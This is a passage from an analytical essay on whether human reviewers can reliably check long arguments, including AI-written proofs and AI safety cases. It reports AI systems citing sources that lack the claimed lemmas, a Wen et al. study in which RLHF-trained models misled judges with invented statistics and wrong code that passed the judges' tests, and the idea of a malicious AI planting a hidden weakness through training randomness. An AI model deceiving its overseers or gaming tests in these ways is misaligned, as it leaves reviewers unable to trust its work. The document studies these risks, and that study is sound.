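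The referees often noticed that AI solutions went through the routine parts in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest steps, calling them standard or citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. One solution to a probability problem cited the literature for two important lemmas. Referees couldn't find either lemma in the cited sources and constructed a counterexample to one, and all three referees recommended rejecting the solution.

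Here specialists caught an error that a less expert reader might have missed because of the confident citation. But the exercise can't show how many others they missed, because nobody planted a known number of errors.

The referees also disagreed fairly often. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), researchers wanted a set of proofs with reliable verdicts. They removed all solutions from one error-prone system, which left about 30, and then kept only those on which the referees agreed. Sixteen remained, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Some disagreements were small, as when one referee called a solution essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions to the wording.

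The exercise gives some evidence that people can check a proof in much less time than they need to find one. The contributors of problem 5, about an equation with random noise, had spent four to five weeks proving their result. One AI system found a correct proof by a different route, and referees assessed it within days.

The referees, however, were expensive compared with the AI systems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117, while checking the 39 solutions took at least 78 expert reports. Even if checking a proof takes an expert less effort than writing one, AI systems can write proofs faster than experts can read them.

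The organisers took this into account in the third round, whose results they released in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result received zero. This penalised systems for wasting referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, got nine of the ten problems right, again allowing for minor errors. The problems and scoring had changed, so this result isn't directly comparable with those from the second round.

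Some AI results are much easier to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted an AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain functions can be reversed. As Monash Lens explains in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, the function was short enough to fit in a social media post. Other mathematicians could quickly confirm that it met the conjecture's conditions and gave the same output for different inputs. Like the solution to the bat-and-ball problem, it was much easier to check than to find.

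### What people still have to judge when a machine checks the proof

By the autumn of 2026, mathematicians no longer had to read every long AI-written proof to know whether it was valid, because AI systems were producing versions that the proof assistant Lean could check. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October and translated it into Lean the next day, while a comparable task had taken Hales's team about 11 years.

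The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Both proofs came with Lean versions.

Lean accepts a step only if its rules allow it, so its checking isn't affected by fatigue, an author's fame or the assumption that a difficult step must be standard. It would have rejected Kempe's double swap, because no correct rule would have allowed it. Lean checks a proof of ten thousand pages in the same way as one of ten pages, though the longer proof takes more computing time.

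But Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. People still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If someone uses natural numbers to state that a company's income minus its costs is never below zero, Lean will accept a proof of this even for a company that is losing money.

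A valid proof can also fail to establish its conclusion because its assumptions contradict one another. The original assumptions in Gödel's proof of God's existence have this flaw. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof assistant would accept a proof from those assumptions that God exists and another that God doesn't. An automated prover found the contradiction only because Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo had it test the assumptions for consistency.

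Checking a formal statement is usually far less work than checking its proof. The Kepler conjecture takes a few lines to state, plus the definitions it uses, while the original proof took 300 pages. For a famous conjecture, many experts already know what the statement should mean, and they have often used the same definitions to prove other results. If a definition were wrong, some of those results would probably have come out wrong too.

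When an AI system defines a new concept and proves a theorem about it, flaws in the definition are harder to catch because there may be no earlier results to test it against. Readers then have to notice what a short definition leaves out, which Gödel's readers failed to do. Many of the important claims in alignment theory aren't yet precise enough to write in Lean.

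## Fatigue and disagreement among working reviewers

The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture stopped after four years because they had run out of energy. Arguments that a proof assistant can't check still depend on human reviewers, who might miss a flaw on page 80 that they would spot on page 2. Studies of programmers, teachers, judges and conference reviewers give some idea of how much fatigue affects judgment and how often two groups of experts reach different verdicts on the same work.

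### Attention to the later parts of a document

Before programmers add a change to a shared program, a colleague usually reads it to look for mistakes. A change often involves several files, which most reviewing tools list alphabetically. A file's name has little to do with how likely it is to contain a mistake, so researchers can use this order to test whether reviewers pay less attention to later files.

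Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, began with records of 219,476 changes to 138 Java projects. Files listed later in a change got fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for how much code had changed, how many people had commented, and whether a file only contained tests. But a file may get few comments because it has few problems, so these records can't show whether reviewers missed anything.

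The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a code change spanning five short files, with fewer than 300 lines in total. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and about half the participants saw these two files in swapped positions. One defect denied some customers a discount they were due. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other defect, a missing command, was found by 52% when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

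Fregnan and colleagues report an effect for only one of the defects. But each participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so we can also compare the two positions within each person. Of the 50 people who found exactly one defect, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time.

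About three-quarters of participants thought the position of a defect had not affected whether they found it. Reviewers may therefore not notice when their attention drops.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 changes and found that 56.7% of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position. This difference is small and may have other causes, since only very large changes have a 30th file.

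The size of a change had a clearer effect on comments. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. If that held at every size, ten extra files would lower the odds by 60%. However, files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This may be because complicated files attract both comments and bugs, but it is still a reason not to assume that a heavily annotated document has been checked well.

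### Grading and parole decisions over a session

Teachers who grade a pile of assignments start afresh with each one, but they may tire as they go. Pei, Wang and Li, in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied this at a large public university whose grading software lists students by surname unless the teacher changes the setting. Wang reports in a summary of the results that assignments graded later got lower grades, more negative comments and more complaints.

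The effect on grades was small. Students whose surnames began with U to Z lost about 0.6 points out of 100, according to The Hechinger Report. The lower grades also show only that teachers became stricter. The complaints suggest that teachers became less accurate too, but students with lower grades have more reason to complain.

The best-known study of this kind, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), found a far larger effect. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day or just after a break, but almost none just before the next break.

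Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

Critics have offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers. But Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

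Glöckner also thought the effect was too large to be plausible. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. When 23 laboratories together tested the kind of mental depletion that Danziger and colleagues had in mind, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations.

He then simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases the judge would approve are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of those the judge would refuse. Approvals are 36% of all cases but only about 13% of those that fit. The approval rate therefore falls steeply towards the end of a session even though the judge treats every prisoner alike.

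This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about it in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the simulated drop shrank to about 15%. Even that drop depended partly on Danziger and colleagues' decision to leave the last 5% of cases in each session out of their analysis.

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system again. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 newly collected rulings, including the last cases. The approval rate fell from 60% to around 30%. The decline did not seem to depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and they found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause.

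The 2011 paper attributes the order of cases to when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, while the 2025 paper cites officials who said the prison service had set it at random. The cases looked similar throughout a session on everything the researchers could measure, but a study of order effects depends on knowing how the order arose.

The judges in the parole research probably did grant fewer requests later in a session, but the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. It could be due to tiredness, hunger or something else. The near-zero approval rate doesn't show how people judge long arguments, particularly since each case took only six minutes.

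### Tiredness, declining attention and lack of time

A reviewer may miss a flaw late in a long argument because she is tired after hours of work, her attention drifted as she read, or she didn't set aside enough time. These problems need different solutions. A break might help if she is tired. If attention drops as reviewers read, team members could each start in a different place. Neither solution helps a reviewer who has two hours for a document that needs twenty.

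These causes can be hard to tell apart, even in an experiment. In the code-review study, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. They may have missed defects in the last file because they spent less time on it, even if they concentrated just as well.

None of these studies measured tiredness or declining attention in people reading arguments that run to tens of pages. The evidence on full-length work is mostly about time spent. The BMJ's reviewers, for example, spent roughly two hours on each paper.

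Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found similar evidence at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Reviews that arrived after the 2014 deadline were shorter and less confident than the others, and gave higher scores. On the 2021 NeurIPS reviewing form, reviewers who chose "fairly confident", the middle of five options, were also stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details.

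The late reviewers were more lenient, whereas judges and teachers became stricter as a session went on. People short of time or energy may favour whichever verdict takes less work. Refusing parole was quicker than granting it, but a reviewer who rejects a paper has to find something wrong with it. If this explanation is right, an overworked reviewer of a safety argument would be more likely to accept it.

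### How often two committees disagree

In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS review process, randomly chose about a tenth of the submissions and had two separate committees review each. The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, this time without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

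| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to the conference | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement expected if committees had accepted the same share of papers at random | 38% | 35% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but the 23% disagreement rate understates how much they disagreed about good papers. Two committees that each reject most submissions can often agree for that reason alone. In 2021, twice as many papers were accepted by only one committee as by both. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

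Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In other cases, the committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee had found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method, that the other had missed.

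By then these senior reviewers could read the other committee's reviews. They said the other committee had been right in only 7% of responses, and stood by their own decision in 45%. Some were no doubt correct to do so, and those who answered may have been unusually careful reviewers. But the low figure fits poorly with the idea that people readily change their minds when they see someone else's good argument.

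Authors were even more generous to their own work. The median author in 2021 gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%, which fits the self-other gap. But co-authors also disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time, so some of the disagreement probably arises because research is hard to rank.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

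Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept whichever papers have the most references. The committees would always agree, but their decisions would be worthless.

If every paper has one right verdict, disagreement sets a lower limit on the number of mistakes. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers in 2021, and one of them must then have been wrong each time, so at least 203 of the 1,764 verdicts (12%) were mistaken. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit, because both committees may also have been wrong about papers on which they agreed. For example, reviewers who all share a hidden premise will all miss the same flaw.

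AI reviewers can also share the same blind spots. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

Reviewers can also disagree without judging arguments badly. NeurIPS reviewers assess a paper's originality and importance as well as its soundness, and reasonable people can differ about the first two. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a reviewer did not share with colleagues. They could not tell how much of that was taste and how much was missed errors.

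Seven years after the 2014 conference, researchers compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. They found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among rejected papers, and concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. However, accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure influence, and an influential paper may be unsound.

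### More work for the same reviewers

NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, but the number of reviewers grew just as fast, from about 1,500 to more than 8,000, so there were still about 1.1 submissions per reviewer. Its committees disagreed no more often in 2021 than in 2014, but the experiments can't show what happens when submissions grow and the number of reviewers doesn't.

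AI may now be creating that situation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites early studies in which researchers who appeared to use generative AI posted 36% to 60% more preprints (papers made public before peer review), perhaps partly because productive researchers are more likely to use AI. But if submissions rose by that much and reviewers had no more time, a two-hour review would shrink to 75–88 minutes.

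Checking also takes up part of the time AI saves. The same paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The paper also describes two researchers at Purdue University who set AI agents to work on problems in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expected a full review to take months.

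### Whether good arguments win in science

This may seem too gloomy, given how successful science has been. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, argue that scientists are good at judging one another's reasons and that good arguments usually win.

Quantitative studies of the historical record found that younger scientists were barely quicker to accept new theories than older ones. This counts against the physicist Max Planck's claim that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Geologists developed the theory of plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and it was in textbooks by the early 1970s. By the end of that decade, nearly 90% of the American geologists in one survey considered it established. Most leading mathematicians accepted Gödel's first incompleteness theorem within a few years, although it ended a research programme central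 to their field.

Scientists could have been following fashion or prestigious colleagues when they accepted new theories. Mercier and Heintz reply that scientists have to work with a new theory in detail, and could hardly do so without understanding most of the arguments for it. Voevodsky's 1993 paper is a counterexample, at least for single arguments, because specialists used it for years without noticing its faulty lemma.

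These examples are also all theories that turned out to be right. They are evidence that scientists accept good arguments, but judging arguments well also requires rejecting bad ones. The medical reviewers who recommended publishing the fake migraine trial accepted poorly supported claims, which Mercier and Heintz say scientists are rarely accused of doing.

Mercier and Heintz are much less optimistic about a reviewer working alone. They describe an experiment by Michael Mahoney in which psychologists reviewed a fake article and were much more critical when its results contradicted their favoured theory. They argue that, as with Mercier's newspaper reader, nobody answers the reviewer's counterarguments, so even bad ones count against the article. Reviewing then partly means producing arguments, with the bias that involves.

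If so, letting authors reply should help. In 2021, NeurIPS gave authors a week to respond to their reviews, and the reviewers then discussed the papers. Over these few weeks of written discussion, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Both committees might have become more accurate without agreeing much more, and some authors replied properly to only one of them.

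The optimistic case is therefore mainly about scientific communities, which have years to discuss a claim and can test it in other ways. Mercier and Heintz give much of the credit to experiments, which can settle disputes that argument alone can't. They also think arguments work best among people who already share many beliefs, as mathematicians do. In fields divided into rival schools, they expect new theories to take longer to gain acceptance, if they ever do.

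## When checking an argument is easier than producing one, in theory

Few of the studies so far compared the effort of checking a piece of work with that of producing it. Alignment researchers disagree about this difference and have argued about it mainly using everyday examples and ideas from computer science.

### The case that checking is generally easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike points out that sports fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't have played in, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers also rely on quick assessments, because it would be impractical to spend as long assessing each employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If those assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

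His main evidence about research comes from NeurIPS. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agree on 77% of papers. However, chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, so the figures are better evidence that reviewing is quick than that it is accurate.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a stronger claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thinks this doubt conflicts with practical experience of research and development, where he says checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

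Reviewers may also have help. Leike explains in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that a bug in a program is much easier to confirm when someone points to the faulty line than to find unaided. The same was true for readers of the contradictory heart study. Leike therefore hopes to start with alignment research whose flaws people could confirm if an AI assistant pointed them out. This requires an assistant that finds the flaws and reports them.

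Leike accepts that checking isn't always easier. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is someone else's. Many nutritional supplements lack the benefits their makers claim, but shoppers can't test them without a laboratory. He also warns that work by a hostile author may be much harder to check. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

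But he thinks people would be in trouble anyway if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Critics answer that human researchers make honest mistakes but rarely design a proposal to look safe when it isn't, so readers can rely partly on their good faith even when they can't check everything.

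### Whether the examples are a fair sample

Leike also cites the conjecture that P ≠ NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a filled-in sudoku grid. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, which is what P ≠ NP means.

Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore implies only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, which is much less impressive than a general rule. He suspects that everyday examples come from a similarly biased sample, because people mostly pay others for work whose results they can judge.

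His counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Critics of this example answer that a reviewer only has to judge the program she is given, not every possible program. If she can't tell whether it halts, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

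Multiplying two enormous primes is a better counterexample. Anyone with a computer can do it, but someone who sees only the result has no known quick way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. Checking is therefore harder than producing in this case, but it becomes easy if the author also provides the two primes.

A reviewer can therefore protect herself to some extent by rejecting work that doesn't give reasons she can follow. This helps with visibly obscure arguments, but not with ones that seem clear and are wrong, such as Kempe's eight-page attempt to prove the four-colour theorem.

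In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are not. In the second group, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, for instance if programmers write thorough tests before they see the code.

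Alignment research probably includes problems of all these kinds. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the parts that experiments and formal methods can check, and wants to use that work to help with the rest.

### Easier than producing, or easy enough

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) restated the dispute using the things in his house. He thinks most of them, from his keyboard to his refrigerator, have faults that make his life worse and that he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, a desk and screen may hold his neck at a bad angle, and he only finds out when it hurts. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers overlook, and he expects alignment work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way.

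Several people replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One said that hidden faults in a refrigerator were irrelevant unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Wentworth answered a similar criticism by saying that one hard-to-check property can be enough to cause disaster. If people's survival depends on an AI system not deceiving them, and they can't check whether it is deceiving them, being able to check everything else doesn't help much.

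Christiano and Wentworth are largely defending different claims. Christiano's is about how much less effort it takes to check an argument than to produce one, while Wentworth is worried about whether reviewers can tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Both could be right, since checking a safety argument might take a hundredth of the effort of writing it, and reviewers might still accept many that are unsound.

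Wentworth also describes a product that works only if all 100 people building it do their part correctly. A long argument can likewise fail because of one wrong step, and we can use basic probability to estimate how much this matters.

### A model of one reader and one argument

The following model is illustrative, and its results are not estimates of how real reviewers perform. An argument has *n* steps and is sound only if all of them hold. Each step is flawed with probability *p*, independently of the others. A reader finds each flaw with probability *d* and accepts the argument if she finds none. For now, she never objects to a sound step.

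The argument is sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At any given step, she finds a flaw with probability pd, because the flaw has to be there and she has to notice it. She therefore gets through all the steps without finding one with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. Since she accepts every sound argument, the chance that an argument she has accepted is sound is the first of these divided by the second:

[(1 − p) / (1 − pd)]ⁿ

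Suppose 2% of steps are flawed (an invented figure) and the reader finds 29% of the flaws, the share of planted major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found in the first paper they reviewed. The table compares this reader with a much better one.

| Chance that the argument is sound | 3 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone checks it | 94% | 36% |
| After a reader who finds 29% of flaws accepts it | 96% | 49% |
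| After a reader who finds 90% of flaws accepts it | 99% | 90% |

Almost all the short arguments the weaker reader accepts are sound, but half of the long ones she accepts are unsound. The difference arises because 64% of the long arguments are unsound to begin with, compared with 6% of the short ones. Her reading is no worse on the long arguments, since she rejects 40% of the unsound long ones and only 29% of the unsound short ones. She catches a larger share of the long ones because they contain more flaws for her to find.

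The result depends almost entirely on the average number of flaws the reader misses, n × p × (1 − d). Doubling an argument's length therefore does as much harm as doubling its author's error rate. For the weaker reader and 50 steps, the average is 0.71. A reader would have to find about 96% of the flaws for an accepted 50-step argument to be as trustworthy as a 3-step argument accepted by the weaker reader.

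### Tired readers and hidden premises

Suppose a reader's detection rate falls steadily from 61% to 36% over 50 steps. These are the rates for one defect in the first and last files of the code-review experiment. Then 59% of the arguments she accepts are sound, compared with 67% if her rate had stayed at 61%. The loss is fairly small because, in the model, flaws are equally likely at any step, so the result depends on her average detection rate.

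Running out of time can do more damage. If a reader finds 90% of flaws but stops halfway through and accepts the rest on trust, only 57% of the arguments she accepts are sound, down from 90%.

Hidden premises are an even bigger problem, because readers may notice almost none of them. Suppose the 50-step argument also depends on five hidden premises, each with a 10% chance of being false, and the reader never notices them. If she finds 90% of the other flaws, the chance that an argument she accepts is sound drops from 90% to 53%. Even if she checked every stated step perfectly, it would be only 59%.

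### False alarms

Real readers also object to sound steps. If a reader objects to 2% of sound steps and rejects an argument after a single objection, they will reject about 64% of sound 50-step arguments.

This strictness doesn't make the arguments she accepts more likely to be sound. With a 29% detection rate, the reader who makes no false objections accepts 75% of all 50-step arguments, and 49% of the accepted ones are sound. The reader who does make false objections accepts only 28%, and 48% of those are sound.

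Checking each objection before acting on it need not take long, since a sound 50-step argument would attract only about one false objection per reader. If Leike is right that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, readers should usually be able to clear up a mistaken objection too. But it can be hard to settle whether a step needs more justification, as the mathematicians who disagreed about the integral of 1/x found.

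### More readers

If five people read the same argument independently and each finds 29% of its flaws, the probability that all five miss a given flaw is 0.71⁵, or 18%, so together they find 82%. If none of them finds a flaw in a 50-step argument, it is 83% likely to be sound. Ten such readers would raise that likelihood to 97%. If each of the ten spent two hours, as the BMJ's reviewers did, checking would take 20 hours in total. Under these assumptions, checking takes far less time than producing most research, even though each reader misses most flaws.

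More readers also make more false objections. If five readers each object to 2% of sound steps, fewer than 1% of sound 50-step arguments would receive no objections. A panel that rejected an argument whenever any member objected would reject almost everything, so someone has to judge the objections.

The benefit of a panel depends on its members missing different flaws. If 29% of flaws were obvious to everyone and the rest invisible to everyone, five readers would be no better than one, and the figure for an accepted argument would stay at 49%.

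The truth is probably in between. Suppose half of all flaws are invisible to everyone, and each reader finds 58% of the others. Each reader still finds 29% of all flaws, but five together find only 49%, about as many as two independent readers would. An argument that all five accept is then 60% likely to be sound. The BMJ's reviewers caught biased randomisation far more often than most other errors, which suggests that some flaws are harder for nearly everyone to catch. A real panel of five would therefore probably find less than the 82% that five independent readers would.

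### Separate lines of support

So far, one bad step has ruined the whole argument. Suppose instead that the 50 steps form five separate arguments of ten steps each, and that any one of the five would establish the conclusion. If the reader who finds 29% of flaws accepts all five, each is 87% likely to be sound. The chance that all five are unsound is about 1 in 23,000, compared with roughly one in two for a single 50-step chain.

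This shows how much the structure of an argument can matter, but the five arguments have to be independent. If they all rely on the same hidden premise with a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in ten. Safety assessments may well contain such shared premises. Their pieces of evidence are also rarely conclusive alone, so a real assessment would usually fall between the single chain and the five independent arguments.

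### The assumptions that matter most

Nobody knows how often the steps in a typical safety argument are flawed, and the results depend heavily on that rate. If a checker catches 29% of flawed steps, an accepted 50-step argument is 97% likely to be sound when one step in a thousand is flawed, but only 2% likely when one step in ten is.

The model also treats every flaw as fatal. Specialists can often repair a mistake and keep the conclusion, as they did with the classification of finite simple groups. If only a tenth of flaws were fatal, and the reader could tell which, an accepted argument would be 93% likely to hold up. A reader who can't find more flaws might still gain a lot by looking for the steps whose failure would matter most.

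Finally, the model uses the same detection rate no matter who wrote the argument. If an AI author's flaws are mostly ones that reviewers overlook, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, the BMJ's figure of 29% is too high for AI-written arguments. Experiments with AI systems have produced arguments in which nobody can find the flaw.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument itself

Even after careful checking, then, a reader should allow some chance that an argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to do this for arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

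Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

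The error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They apply this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that the risk of the RHIC collider in New York creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the physicists' upper limit on the yearly risk.

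The safety case had a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies, after countless natural collisions, as evidence that such collisions are harmless. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most had not. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. After correcting for it, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion had been right, but the experts who relied on it had missed a hidden premise.

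Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model includes everything relevant and whether the calculations are correct. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy, so checking their arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

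The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was stronger because it used several arguments. The first was that any microscopic black holes would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. If that was wrong too, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago.

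*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of those authors, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Three lines of support justify much more confidence than one, but not that much, because the chance that they share a mistake in the physics is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Allowing for mistakes nearly always raises an estimate as small as one in a billion, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also consider that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

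The weak point of their method is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. They admit that nobody has much idea of its value for the collider, and a critic who assumes a high enough value can make almost anything look dangerous.

The same correction matters even when the estimated risk isn't tiny, if the argument has a large chance of being flawed. Suppose a 50-step safety assessment concludes that a new AI agent has a 1% chance of scheming, and that the chance would be 10% if the argument were unsound. If the reader who finds 29% of flaws accepts the argument, the developer should put the overall risk at about 5.6%. If the reader who finds 90% accepts it, the overall risk is about 1.9%. In both cases, more than half of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, and the developer has to estimate that part without relying on the argument.

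## People judging arguments written by AI systems

AI-written arguments may be harder to judge than human ones, because developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that people approve of. People rate the system's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the system so that the second model scores its answers highly. This rewards answers that look right to the raters, even if they are wrong.

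### Judging a model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who judge a model's answers. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The judges saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

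The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with people's general preferences between chatbots.

| | Reading (ratings of similar arguments) | Reading (general preferences) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
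| Wrong answers that judges accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In one of the reading experiments, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

In the programming task, judges became more lenient after training and also worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. They approved about 14 percentage points more programs, and their error rate rose by the same amount. If the share of correct programs hardly changed, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

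Training seems to have removed the signs that judges used to spot wrong arguments. Before training, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its wrong arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model then produced incorrect programs that passed every one of the three to five tests that judges wrote. Its code was also more tangled and so harder to check by reading.

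The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual rather than apparent correctness, the models misled judges much less often.

This is an early result with small models, and the judges had little time. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed. An expert with a week might do much better, though a more capable model might also be more convincing. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often a model would mislead an expert reviewer.

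### Advice from a single AI system

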